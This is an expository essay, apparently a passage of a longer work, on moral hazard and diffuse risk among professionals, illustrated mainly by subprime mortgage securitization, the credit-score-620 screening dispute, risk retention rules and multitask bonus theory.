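# Moral hazard and diffuse risk when professionals adopt risky technologies

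## Moral hazard, externality and diffuse risk

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss and cannot fully observe what you do. The term comes from insurance, where a shopkeeper insured against fire has a little less reason to check the wiring. Economists now apply it to employees, lenders, contractors and almost anyone else who acts partly at another's expense. Even a competent professional may adopt a dangerous practice because they receive the gain while others bear most of the possible loss.

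That may explain some famous failures, such as American lenders' subprime mortgages to risky borrowers before the 2007–2008 financial crisis and the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. It might also apply to the software firms that took "move fast" as a motto and the people who now build or use AI systems. But a simpler explanation for all these cases is that the people involved believed the practice was safe.

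### From fire insurance to hidden action

Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, traced the term to nineteenth-century fire insurers, who used it to mean bad character exposed to temptation. They applied it to people as well as situations, and a person called a "moral hazard" was someone to whom a prudent company would not sell a policy. Many people already thought that insurance encouraged carelessness. On Baker's reading, the insurers added the claim that they could control this effect.

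Economists kept the idea that insurance creates a temptation, but dropped the implication of bad character. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, pointed out that householders cannot wholly control whether their house burns down, but their carelessness changes the odds, and arson is the extreme case. Medical insurance has the same problem, since the bill depends on which doctor the patient picks and how much treatment the doctor is willing to give. Arrow thought that doctors limit the problem somewhat, because they act as a check for the insurer by certifying that treatment is necessary. He considered this check weak because nobody controls the doctors, and it may suit them or please their patients to prescribe more expensive treatment.

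Five years later the economist Mark Pauly explained the mechanism in a comment on Arrow, which *The economics of moral hazard* (2010) reprints in part. Each policyholder may know that heavy use of medical care raises everyone's premium, but the cost of one person's extra use falls almost entirely on the others, so no one has a reason to hold back. Pauly recognized this as a prisoners' dilemma, where each person does better by not showing restraint, whatever the others do, and all end up worse off. He attributed the behaviour to ordinary rationality, not "moral perfidy". The best insurance policy would therefore leave some costs with the patient. Arrow conceded the point in print straight afterwards, according to Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history of the exchange.

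Baker holds that economists exaggerate how strong moral hazard is in practice. However, the health economist Amy Finkelstein, quoted in Econlib (2015), concluded that Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, raises annual medical spending by about 25 percent. That is a large response, but it concerns how much of a service people use, which is quite different from how carefully they avoid accidents. There is also reason to expect insured patients to stay fairly careful whatever their policy covers, because, as Arrow noted, the cost of treatment is only part of the loss from an illness, and the patient still suffers the pain and the lost time. A professional whose mistake injures a stranger has no such stake. So even if Baker is right about household and health insurance, the argument probably applies less to professionals.

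Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gave the problem its general form. One party, the principal, depends on the actions of another, the agent, and cannot see them. What the principal cannot see, no contract can reward or punish. Pay can follow the outcome instead, but luck also affects the outcome, and an agent who dislikes risk will not want to carry all of it. Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run. With the numbers he chose, an owner who could watch the repairman would get one unit of effort under the best contract. An owner who sees only how long the machine ran gets half a unit, again under the best contract available, and the machine runs on average half as long. Holmstrom also proved that, in his model, any extra information about the agent's effort, however imperfect, lets both sides do better. Supervision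 and accounting have this use even when they catch only some of the shirking. (His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how he later turned to employees with several tasks.)

### Neighbouring ideas

Moral hazard is often confused with adverse selection. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, distinguish them by timing. Under moral hazard, both sides have the same information when they sign the contract, and one then acts unobserved by the other, as when a builder skimps on the foundations. Under adverse selection, one side already knows something the other doesn't when they sign, as when a builder knows that his crew cannot lay foundations.

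An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision. In Arrow's example, someone who skips a vaccination has presumably weighed the risk to their own health, but they also endanger other people without compensating them. Parra and Winter say that moral hazard differs because it arises between parties to a contract, such as an insurer and its customer, whereas a factory that pollutes a river generally has no contract with the city downstream that gets its drinking water there. They admit that the distinction is slight, since anyone who regards law and custom as a contract among all members of society can call every externality a moral hazard.

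A single act by a professional often involves both moral hazard and an externality. An engineer who skips a test has a contract with an employer but none with the person who later walks under the bridge. The engineer's own calculation is much the same towards both, but the employer, unlike the pedestrian, can inspect the work or rewrite the terms of pay.

Negligence is a legal judgement that someone took less care than the law required, whatever the reason. A tired driver can be negligent even with his own children in the car, where moral hazard would be an odd explanation. Fraud requires deception. Moral hazard can become fraud, as when an owner burns down a building for the insurance money, but it can also occur without deception. A professional who openly follows a risky practice accepted by the whole trade deceives nobody, but may still be taking less care because others will bear the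 loss.

### When a shortcut pays

Suppose a professional can take a shortcut that brings her a private gain *b*, which might be a bonus or just a free afternoon. The shortcut creates a chance *p* of a loss of size *L*, and she personally bears a share *s* of that loss. If she cares only about her own expected gains and losses, she takes the shortcut when

*b* > *s* × *p* × *L*

Society as a whole, which includes her, expects to lose when *p* × *L* exceeds the total gain to everybody.

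If a shortcut is worth $10,000 to a professional and nothing to anyone else, but carries a 1 percent chance of a $5 million loss, the expected loss is $50,000. If she would bear 2 percent of any loss, her share of that is $1,000. She can therefore expect to gain $9,000, while the expected net loss to society, including her, is $40,000. Her expected gain shrinks as her share of the loss rises, and it reaches zero at 20 percent, when her part of the expected loss is $10,000. At 100 percent, her expected net loss is the same as society's.

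The rule is a simplification, because the value of *s* describes her incentive and only suggests how she will act. Arrow assumed that people normally dislike risk. If so, a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 (her 2 percent of the loss) will weigh on her more heavily than a certain bill for $1,000, and she will stop at some share below 20 percent. She may also care about the people she could harm. Parra and Winter remark in a footnote that love solves the moral hazard problem, because in an ideal marriage each spouse feels the other's costs as their own. Professional pride and ordinary decency have the same effect, though presumably a weaker one, and raise the share of the loss that she acts on above the share that she would pay.

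A shortcut can be good for society even when *s* is small. If this one also brought customers $60,000 in benefits, the total gain would be $70,000 against an expected loss of $50,000, and society would want her to take it. In much useful innovation, the innovator bears only a little of the risk. But when *s* is small, her decision doesn't depend on whether the total gain exceeds the total expected loss, so she takes good and bad shortcuts alike.

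A share as low as 2 percent can arise in ordinary ways. The professional may sell the risk, as a lender does when it sells a loan to investors. She may be paid well before the loss occurs. If she has a one in ten chance of still being in the job by then, a penalty that applies only to current employees has a tenth of its force. Limits on liability can also reduce her share, because someone with $100,000 in assets cannot pay more than 2 percent of a $5 million claim. Many people may also share responsibility. If fifty colleagues sign off on a design and would split the blame evenly, each bears 2 percent, even if any one of them could have stopped it.

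The effects of these arrangements also multiply. A professional who has sold half of the risk, and who has an even chance of leaving before the rest matters, bears on average a quarter of it. The economics are the same even though no insurance policy is involved. Arnott and Stiglitz, in *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, define moral hazard to cover implicit as well as explicit insurance, and an employer who absorbs the losses from an employee's mistakes is providing implicit insurance.

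### Why the people at risk seldom organize

Other people bear the remaining 98 percent of the loss. Often they do not object because the risk is diffuse, meaning that the possible loss is spread over many people, over time or over many causes, so no one has much reason or ability to prevent it.

Olson (1965) explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He argued, contrary to what social scientists had tended to assume, that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it the way a single person acts on a personal interest, even if they are all rational and agree on what they want. If the group wins, every member enjoys the result whether or not they helped, and in a large group one member's help makes no noticeable difference to whether it wins. So each member rationally leaves the work to the others.

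In the running example, if the $4.9 million that the professional does not bear is spread over a million people, each of them faces a 1 percent chance of losing about $5. That is an expected loss of 5 cents, which is too small to complain about. If a thousand professionals take the same shortcut, the expected loss to the public rises to $49 million, and a $100,000 campaign that ended the practice would save the public 490 times its cost. Yet a member of the public who paid for the campaign would save only $49. If ten companies bore the whole loss instead, each would save $4.9 million, and any one of them would have reason to pay for the campaign alone. Olson made the same comparison in a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), where he noted that a member of a group of ten gets a tenth of the benefit of acting, while a member of a group of a million gets a millionth.

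People also ignore very small losses. Olson compared such losses to the mild squeeze of a handshake, which provokes no reaction, whereas a tightening vise hurts and makes a man pull away. He closed the book with the "forgotten groups", such as taxpayers, consumers and migrant farm workers, who share urgent interests and suffer in silence.

Large groups can organize when someone can compel their members, or when members get a separate reward that outsiders do not. Olson called such rewards and penalties selective incentives. Professional associations have many of them. They offer journals, referrals, insurance and certification, and in some professions nobody may practise without joining. Olson observed that doctors and lawyers usually organized before trade unions appeared. Selective incentives therefore give professionals who take risks an advantage, because they often have an association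 to represent them when the people who bear the risks have none.

Taken literally, Olson's argument goes too far. Ostrom notes that it became known as the "zero contribution thesis", but people do give money to campaigns whose success they would have enjoyed for free. Olson himself thought his theory was of little use for charities or for devotees of lost causes. Government may also step in where the harm is large and visible, as it has with laws on air pollution. But a risk spread over time or over many causes is a harder case than any of Olson's. His taxpayers know that they pay tax, whereas people who will be injured in ten years by a shortcut taken today don't yet know that they belong to a group, and even afterwards they may be unable to tell what injured them.

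### A small share or a mistaken probability

Everything so far assumes that the professional knows *p*. Holmstrom's basic model makes this assumption explicitly, with both parties agreeing on the probabilities. The extension at the end of his paper allows only for an agent who knows more than the principal, so neither version covers an agent who is wrong about the probabilities.

Suppose the professional sincerely believes that the shortcut with the 1 percent chance of disaster has only a one-in-a-thousand chance. She now thinks the expected loss is $5,000, so she would take the shortcut for $10,000 even if she had to bear the whole loss herself. Her choice is therefore not moral hazard. This underestimate is easy to make, because someone who takes the shortcut once a year for twenty years has about an 82 percent chance of never seeing the loss, and twenty years without a disaster feel like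 good evidence of safety.

The two professionals look the same from the outside because each one's choice depends on *s* multiplied by the *p* she believes in. An observer who sees only that she took the shortcut cannot tell which of the two was low. She probably thinks the risk is small if she also runs it with her own savings or her own family, and probably knows it is not if she is careful with her own money but careless with her clients'. If people in her position took more care once a new rule made them keep more of the loss, with the danger itself unchanged, that would suggest their small share of the loss had influenced them. Private warnings and attempts at concealment also suggest that people knew of the danger, though a warning from one colleague does not establish what another believed.

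Making the professional bear 20 percent of the loss deters her only if she knows the odds of a loss. If she mistakenly puts them at one in a thousand, she needs better evidence or someone with the authority to stop her.

The two explanations can also reinforce each other. If she bears 2 percent of the harm, the shortcut benefits her as long as the chance of disaster is below 10 percent. Her self-interested choice is the same whether the true chance is 0.1 percent or 9 percent, so she has no selfish reason to find out. She may sincerely believe that the practice is safe because she would bear so little of the harm if she were wrong.

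## How subprime lenders sold on the risk they created

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to someone with a poor credit history. If the lender keeps the loan, its share of any loss from default, *s*, is 100 percent. But in the early 2000s, American lenders increasingly sold their subprime loans for securitization, which means pooling loans and selling investors claims on the payments. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) reports that new subprime lending grew from $190 billion in 2001 to $600 billion in 2006. Over the same period, new subprime securities went from amounting to 46 percent of that lending to 75 percent.

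Lenders also took bigger risks. Among subprime loans that ended up in securities, the share with full documentation fell from 69 percent in 1999 to 58 percent in 2006, while the share of borrowers with a second mortgage that the first lender didn't know about rose from 0.5 percent to 27.5 percent. Moral hazard would produce this pattern, but so would a belief that house prices would keep rising.

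### One loan's route to an investor

Ashcraft and Schuermann traced a pool of 3,949 loans made in the second quarter of 2006 by New Century Financial, the country's second-largest subprime lender. The loans totaled $881 million, an average of about $223,000 each, and most had an adjustable rate. In the simplest version, the borrower paid about 8.6 percent interest for two years and then a market rate plus about 6.2 percentage points. Even if market rates did not change, the monthly payment would rise by 14 percent after two years and by another 12 percent six months later. A borrower who initially spent 40 percent of gross income on the mortgage would then be spending 50 percent. Ashcraft and Schuermann supposed that the lenders expected these borrowers to refinance before the payments went up.

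The borrower might come through a broker, who normally earns a commission when the loan closes and never owns the loan, so a default two years later costs the broker little or nothing.

The originator, the lender that makes the loan, also earns its money early. The borrower pays fees at closing, and the originator then sells the loan at a profit. A buyer might pay $102 million for $100 million of loans because it expects years of interest. The originator carries some risk until the sale. A specialist lender with no deposits has to borrow the money it lends, and a bank might advance only $9 million against $10 million of mortgages, leaving $1 million of the lender's own money at stake.

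Selling the loans left the originator with fewer risks. New Century gave the buyer 26 promises about the pool, including that no borrower was behind on payments and that it had not encouraged anyone to take a more expensive type of loan than they qualified for. If a promise proved false, New Century generally had to buy the loan back. According to *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), buyers could typically also return a loan that defaulted within three months. But if the promises were true and the borrower defaulted in the third year, New Century owed nothing.

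The promises also depended on New Century's ability to pay. The company struggled with early defaults at the start of 2007, failed to meet a demand for more collateral from its own lenders on 2 March, and filed for bankruptcy on 2 April. An originator with so little capital is partly judgment-proof, meaning it cannot fully pay for the harm it could cause. New Century did suffer, as did dozens of other specialist lenders that failed in the same half-year, but Ashcraft and Schuermann attribute those failures largely to demands for collateral on loans the firms had not yet sold. Losses on the loans they had already sold fell mostly on others.

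A subsidiary of Goldman Sachs bought the New Century loans and resold them to a trust, a legal shell that issues the securities and protects investors if the seller goes bankrupt. When the securities sell, a packager like this collects fees from the investors and anything they pay above face value. From then on, the investors bear the credit losses, except on any securities the packager keeps.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated the securities. The packager paid for the ratings, and such work brought Moody's 44 percent of its revenue in 2006. A rating agency bears none of the credit losses but risks its reputation, so Ashcraft and Schuermann found it hard to imagine that an agency would deliberately inflate ratings to earn fees.

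Ocwen, a loan servicing company, took over collecting payments in August 2006. Its annual fee was half a percent of the outstanding balance, initially about $4.4 million. Servicers take their fee each month before investors are paid. They earn more the longer a loan stays outstanding, so they have a reason to delay foreclosure even when a quick sale would be better for investors.

Investors such as the Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund, which Ashcraft and Schuermann used as a typical case, pay at the start, collect interest over years and bear nearly all the credit losses. They don't share those losses equally, because the packager divides the claims on the pool into tranches, slices that take losses in a fixed order. The bottom slice absorbs every loss until nothing is left of it, and then the slice above it starts to lose. Investors in the top slices earn the least interest and lose money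 only if losses on the pool are very large.

*7 Deadly Frictions in Subprime Mortgage Securitization*, a set of slides about Ashcraft and Schuermann's work, lists the lower slices of an $881 million pool. The unrated bottom slice was 1.4 percent of the pool, or $12.3 million. The third slice above it was 0.8 percent of the pool and was rated BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. Leaving aside surplus interest, which can also absorb losses, the owners of this BBB- slice would start losing money when losses reached 3.1 percent of the pool and would lose everything at 3.9 percent. If each foreclosure lost $100,000, 273 foreclosures among the pool's 3,949 loans would use up the protection beneath the slice, and another 71 would wipe it out.

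Most of these parties had some reason to check the one before them. Ashcraft and Schuermann speculated that the checks failed first among investors. Investors judge fund managers against their peers, and subprime securities paid more than corporate bonds with the same rating. The first managers to buy them probably did their own research. Others then bought to keep up and did less research. Once buyers had stopped checking, packagers had less reason to check originators, and new credit derivatives let them shed the risk on whatever they still held. That left the rating agencies' models as the only check on bad loans, and originators could exploit whatever the models missed.

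### The value of a $500 check

Suppose that extra screening, such as calling the borrower's employer to find out whether the job is likely to last, costs a lender $500 per loan and reduces expected losses by $800. A lender that keeps the loan comes out $300 ahead by screening, so it makes the call.

A lender that sells the loan would also make the call if buyers could see that it had, because they would pay up to $800 more for the loan. But the call provides soft information, meaning information about a borrower that is not recorded in the data passed to investors. Buyers see a credit score, an interest rate and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. They pay the same for two loans that look alike on these measures, so the lender saves $500 by not calling.

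In a mathematical model built by Rajan and colleagues, investors pay less for loans because they realize that lenders who sell their loans will skip the screening. No single lender can get a better price by screening, because it can't prove that it did, so the $300 is lost without any deception.

A lender might still screen because it wants to keep selling to the same buyers, or because a large buyer audits its files. Because of these incentives, only data can show how much worse lenders screened in practice, and economists have argued about it for years.

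### The dispute over a credit score of 620

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2007, final version published in 2010), Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues made the best-known attempt to answer this question. Comparing sold loans with kept ones would prove little, because lenders may sell different kinds of loans from those they keep. Comparing years with a lot of securitization to years with little has a similar problem, since house prices and much else changed too. Keys and colleagues therefore looked for two groups of nearly identical borrowers whose loans were not equally easy to sell.

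Keys and colleagues compared loans to borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620. The usual American credit score is the FICO score, which is between 500 and 800 for nearly everyone. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, had advised caution about borrowers below 620. The researchers argued that private investors adopted the same cutoff, which made a loan to someone with a score of 620 easier to sell than a loan to someone with 619. The two borrowers are about equally risky, so if the one with 620 defaults more often, the lender presumably looked at that application less carefully.

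Their data covered more than one million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, all of them securitized. Among low-documentation loans, those with little or no proof of income, more than twice as many fell just above the cutoff as just below it. Interest rates and loan-to-value ratios (loan size relative to house value) were almost the same on both sides. Yet the loans just above 620 defaulted within two years at a rate 10 to 25 percent higher than the 5 percent average, or roughly half a percentage point to one point. In a summary for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders must have screened the loans above the cutoff less, since ease of securitization was "the only remaining difference" between the loans.

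At a score of 600, full-documentation loans showed a similar jump in numbers but no significant difference in defaults. This fits the soft-information explanation, because lenders have less left to find out about borrowers who have documented their income and assets. The default gap among low-documentation loans also appeared at independent lenders, which sell nearly all the loans they make. That makes it less likely that lenders were keeping the good loans below the cutoff and selling the bad ones.

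Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argued instead that lenders looked harder at borrowers with scores below 620 because Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae had told them to. In 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders telling them to do a basic review of borrowers with scores above 660, a comprehensive review of those between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed review of those below 620. Fannie Mae issued similar guidelines. Lenders who sold loans to these companies were contractually bound to follow the guidelines. The companies also built the cutoffs into the software that most lenders used to assess applications, including those for loans they meant to keep or to sell to private packagers.

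Such a rule can make sense without any moral hazard. An interview costs about the same for every applicant, but it is less likely to uncover a hidden problem when the applicant has a high score. Above some score, an interview isn't worth the cost, even for a lender that keeps all its loans. Defaults will then jump at that score, because the lender doesn't interview applicants just above it and so misses some of their hidden problems.

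Bubb and Kaufman used data that included the loans lenders had kept. At a credit score of 620, both the number of loans and the default rate jumped, but the proportion of loans that lenders sold did not. Keys and colleagues had mainly counted sold loans, which can be misleading. If a lender approves 100 applicants with a score of 619 and 200 with a score of 620, and sells nine in ten loans from each group, the number of sold loans doubles from 90 to 180. But the lender is equally likely to sell a loan at either score, so its incentive to screen is the same.

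Keys and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Georgia in 2002 and New Jersey in 2003 passed laws against predatory lending that made private securitization much harder. The jump in defaults at 620 shrank while the laws were in force and returned after both states relaxed them. Keys and colleagues argued that the laws should have made no difference if the cutoff had nothing to do with securitization. But Bubb and Kaufman pointed out that the laws were mainly meant to prevent defaults, for instance by requiring lenders to have good reason to think that certain borrowers could pay. They also found that the laws did not change the proportion of loans that lenders sold.

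Keys, Seru and Vig eventually replied in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012). They now had data on both securitized and bank-held loans, and they limited their claim to low-documentation loans in the subprime market. They said securitization affected the screening of these loans through both the chance of selling a loan and the time it took to sell. The time matters because the lender bears the loss if a loan defaults before the sale. In an earlier draft, they had argued that Bubb and Kaufman missed the effect because they mixed loans bound for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans bound for private packagers.

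Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, had already answered that draft. At least 18 percent of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both a government-sponsored company and a private packager at different times, so the two markets were not separate. The jump in defaults also appeared among loans from 2008 and 2009, after private securitization had collapsed. They found no economically significant jump in the time it took to sell a loan. They also objected to studying low-documentation loans separately, because deciding how much paperwork to ask for is part of screening.

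They also thought the numbers in the draft didn't fit its argument. At one lender, the proportion of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at the cutoff, from a base of over 90 percent, while the default rate rose by 10 points from a base of about 12 percent. It does seem unlikely that such a small change in sales nearly doubled defaults. But the lender kept less than 10 percent of its loans to begin with, so keeping 1.7 points fewer cut its stake by at least a sixth. That could have led it to stop screening if it was already close to doing so, though this would be quite a coincidence.

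Bubb and Kaufman seem to have the stronger argument. In the journal version of their paper (2014), they concluded that the cutoffs provide no evidence about moral hazard, and that people should become less confident that securitization led to lax screening. That is reasonable for people whose confidence came from the 620 study, but it doesn't mean that lenders who sold their loans screened as well as those who kept them.

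Bubb and Kaufman's own history suggests that buyers' control over lenders may have mattered. Lenders already sold about 65 percent of all new mortgages in 1993, compared with about 68 percent in 2006. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wrote detailed guidelines for the loans they bought and could stop dealing with any lender that ignored them. A private packager that ignored its own checks did not have this control over lenders.

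Furfine (2018), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, also describes two studies whose evidence does not depend on credit score cutoffs. Demiroglu and James found that loans were better when the originator and the packager belonged to the same group. Begley and Purnanandam found that loans performed better in deals with a thicker first-loss slice. These results fit the moral hazard explanation, but packagers may simply keep more of the risk when they already know that the loans are good.

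### Why the default models failed

Rajan and colleagues reasoned that if lenders stopped collecting soft information, interest rates would depend more and more on the data that investors could see. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios accounted for 3 percent of the variation in interest rates on securitized subprime loans in 1997, and almost 50 percent by 2006. Cheaper computing might also have led lenders to set rates by formula, so this result doesn't prove much on its own.

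The second prediction was that if lenders had changed how they chose borrowers, a statistical model that had worked on old loans would fail on new ones, even for borrowers who looked the same on paper. Suppose that 100 people with a score of 600 and no proof of income apply for loans in 1998. A loan officer talks to them all and turns down the 30 who seem likely to lose their jobs. Of the 70 who get loans, 7 default. In 2005 another 100 people with the same score apply, and all of them get loans without talking to anyone. The model still predicts that 10 percent will default, but the borrowers now include the 30 whom a loan officer would have turned down, so the true figure might be 20 percent.

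Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitization was less common, and used it to predict defaults on later loans. It predicted too few, and the error grew as securitization increased. The errors were larger for the borrowers a lender most needs to talk to, those with low credit scores, high loan-to-value ratios or little documentation. The model's age alone does not seem to explain the errors, although models do tend to get worse with age. When the team used an early group of low-documentation loans to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, the errors averaged about zero.

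Falling house prices probably explain a good part of the later errors, but the model was already predicting too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, while prices were still rising. When the team re-estimated the model as new loans came in and included the change in house prices over the two years after each loan, about half of the error remained. Other changes, such as stronger competition between lenders, may explain some of that remainder. The study also compares different periods, which Keys and colleagues had warned against, and two of its three researchers, Seru and Vig, also worked on the Keys paper. Still, the errors appeared where the theory predicted, which a general economic decline would explain less well.

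If Rajan and colleagues are right, some firms responded to moral hazard and others made honest mistakes. Originators bore little of the loss and stopped collecting soft information. Rating agencies and investors, who relied on models from a period of more careful lending, could then underestimate the chance of default without realizing it. In November 2007 Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on no-documentation loans by about 60 percent. By then an index of the top-rated subprime securities had been falling for months.

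### Making packagers keep 5 percent

Congress tried to raise *s* directly in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American financial reform after the crisis. The act introduced risk retention, a rule that whoever packages loans must keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk and may not hedge that share or pass it on. Furfine explains that the packager can comply by keeping 5 percent of every slice, a first-loss slice worth 5 percent of the deal, or a combination of the two.

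These options give lenders very different incentives to run the $500 check. A lender that packages its own loans and keeps 5 percent of every slice also keeps 5 percent of every loss. The check therefore saves it only $40, so it won't run it. The lender would have to keep 62.5 percent of every loss before the check became worthwhile. The 5 percent stake does encourage it to take precautions that cost less than a twentieth of the losses they prevent.

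If the lender keeps the first-loss slice instead, it absorbs losses before the investors do. The check then saves the lender the whole $800, so it screens as carefully as if it had kept the entire loan.

That holds only while losses stay within the slice, so the slice gives the weakest incentive to a lender that already expects heavy losses. On a $200 million pool, the slice is worth $10 million. If losses will be about $4 million, the lender gains from every loss it prevents. If they will be about $20 million whether it screens or not, it loses the whole slice either way, and the $800 goes to the investors above it. With an even chance of each, the lender expects to save only $400, so it skips the check.

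Investors seem to prefer deals in which someone has kept the first losses. In *Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation*, Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi (2019) found that investors in commercial mortgage securities accepted lower yields, relative to market rates, when the retained piece was purely first-loss. They interpret the choice to keep that piece as a signal of loan quality, because a packager with good loans expects to lose less on it. If so, the loans in those deals may have been better to begin with.

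The rule exempts most home loans. Regulators exempted deals that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee while under government control, reasoning that the two companies already bear all the credit risk. They also exempted "qualified residential mortgages", which must meet certain standards, as a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis explains. Furfine cites research by Floros and White that questions the definition of these mortgages because it ignores credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, both of which predict default. The final text in the Federal Register (2014) also reduced the requirement for some business, commercial property and car loans. American Banker's *Five things you need to know about risk retention* observed that most of the securitized market in single-family mortgages had little to worry about in the near term.

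Researchers have therefore looked mainly at commercial mortgages, which are loans on property like offices, shopping centres and apartment buildings. About 40 percent of that securitized market, by value, had no exemption. Furfine compared how two groups of loans changed after 24 December 2016: 12,836 loans in deals without a government-sponsored guarantee, which had to comply from that date, and 49,319 in guaranteed deals, which did not. Anything else that affected the whole market at the same time should have shown up in both groups.

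Relative to the exempt loans, the loans under the rule began to look safer. Their loan-to-value ratios fell by about 3.6 percentage points, and the properties' income rose by about a quarter of the yearly debt payments. Their interest rates also rose by 0.47 percentage points, or $47,000 a year on a $10 million loan. Nearly all the exempt loans were on apartment buildings or care homes, so the two groups were not closely matched, but Furfine found broadly similar changes among apartment buildings alone.

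He also found that loans under the rule were less likely to get into trouble than their recorded features would predict. This result matters most for moral hazard, because the recorded features leave out soft information, but it is also the least certain. By June 2018 only 4.6 percent of all the loans in the sample had any kind of problem, and about 80 percent of the borrowers on those loans were still paying on time. The estimated reduction was 4.8 percentage points, which is suspiciously large when so few loans were in trouble. Furfine called the evidence preliminary, although the published version, Furfine (2020), kept the conclusion. *Risk Retention Rules and the Issuance of Commercial Mortgage Backed Securities* (2024) also reports a lower probability of default after the rule, along with slower credit growth and less "rating shopping", in which packagers look for the agency that will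 give the best rating.

Packagers behaved as if the rule would cost them something. In the first half of 2016, the typical non-exempt loan took 3.5 months to reach a securitized deal. In the six months before the deadline, that time fell to just over two months, with no obvious change for exempt loans.

The rule applies to the packager, but the originator may be a different firm with no stake in the loans, so the packager has to monitor the originator's lending. In Furfine's apartment-building sample, loan-to-value ratios fell only for loans that the packager had made itself, which suggests that the rule did little to make other originators more careful.

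In commercial mortgages, the packager can also sell the first-loss slice to a specialist investor, who must hold it for at least five years. These investors examine the loans before buying and can insist on removing some. They did this before the crisis too, but they had a much smaller stake and could sell it at once, and in the years just before the crash they rarely removed any loans. Their slice averaged 3.4 percent of the deal's face value between 2004 and 2007. Under the new rule it averages 10.3 percent, because the 5 percent requirement is based on sale price and such risky securities sell for about half their face value.

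A fixed minimum makes the size of the first-loss slice less informative. Before the crisis, riskier pools came with thicker slices, so other investors could infer something about the loans from the size of the slice. Under the rule, nearly every slice is about the same size.

Willen, whose 2014 paper Furfine cites, objects to risk retention altogether. He argues that the crisis was worse partly because financial firms had too much real estate on their own books, and that forcing them to keep more would have added to the danger. Those holdings are hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone in the business was knowingly passing on bad loans. Risk retention also does little to prevent honest mistakes, because a lender that puts the chance of default at a tenth of its true level will skip the $500 check even on a loan it keeps.

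## How pay for volume weakens care

Risk retention changes what a lending firm stands to lose, but the person who approves a loan is usually an employee. Even if her bank keeps every loan it makes, her share of the loss from a default, *s*, is close to zero. If the bank also pays her for each loan she approves, she gains at once, which puts her in much the same position as a lender that sells its loans.

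A bank might pay people for loan volume because it can count its loans on the day it makes them, whereas it may need years to find out how carefully someone chose them.

### Bonuses when only some of the work is measurable

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how a bonus affects an employee who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. It begins with the American debate over paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect creative thinking and drill whatever was on the test. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina tried to improve her own rating by giving her geography students the answers to a state test.

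In the simplest version of the model, an employee divides her effort between two tasks. Her pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate, α, multiplied by her measured output. She adds effort to each task until the extra pay is no longer worth the extra time and tiredness. If an hour is equally tiring on either task, even a tiny bonus for one gives her a reason to drop the other completely.

A salary works better than one might expect. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people are happy to do a certain amount of work and need extra pay only to go beyond it, so an employee on a salary will put in an ordinary week. Because she earns the same whichever task she does, she has no reason to object when her manager tells her how to divide her time.

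Suppose an engineer on a salary works 40 hours a week, 30 of them building a product and 10 testing it for safety. Each hour of building is worth $100. Without any testing, the expected loss from accidents would be $3,000 a week. The ten hours of testing prevent all of it, so her week is worth $3,000. Her firm then introduces a bonus for building, and she works 45 hours without testing anything. Output rises to $4,500, but after the expected loss her week is worth only $1,500. She would have to build for more than 60 hours for her week to be worth more than it was before the bonus. But if the accidents hurt strangers who cannot make the firm pay, the firm sees only the extra output and may consider the bonus a success.

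Most jobs are less extreme, because a bonus displaces some of the unmeasured work but not all of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom derived the best bonus rate for that case. If the firm can measure output exactly, their formula reduces to

α = *B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on output, *B*₂ is the value of a little more effort on safety, and *k* is the amount of safety effort that each extra unit of output effort displaces. If an extra hour of building is worth $100 and displaces 12 minutes of testing worth $300 an hour, the best bonus is $40 an hour. If it displaces 30 minutes of testing, the formula gives minus $50, so the firm should pay no bonus for building. The best rate is also lower when measurements are unreliable and the employee dislikes risk. But if testing makes building easier, *k* is negative and the bonus should be more than $100.

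An employer can avoid much of this problem by giving the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the tasks that are easiest to measure should go into one job with strong bonuses, and the rest into another with weaker ones. By this reasoning, a firm that pays its builders by output should have someone else do the safety testing. Employers can also check quality directly, as manufacturers that pay by the piece often do.

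Ownership is another way to keep pay for volume from weakening care. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus on sales or profit. A franchisee can safely have such a strong incentive to sell because she also owns the restaurant's future business, and loses some of it if she lets the place get dirty. But ownership protects only what the owner owns. A haulier who owns her lorry has more reason to look after the engine than to worry about the people she might hit.

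The argument so far is theoretical. Two experiments with loan officers suggest that bonuses do affect how carefully employees work, though less than pure self-interest would predict.

### An American bank's year of bonuses

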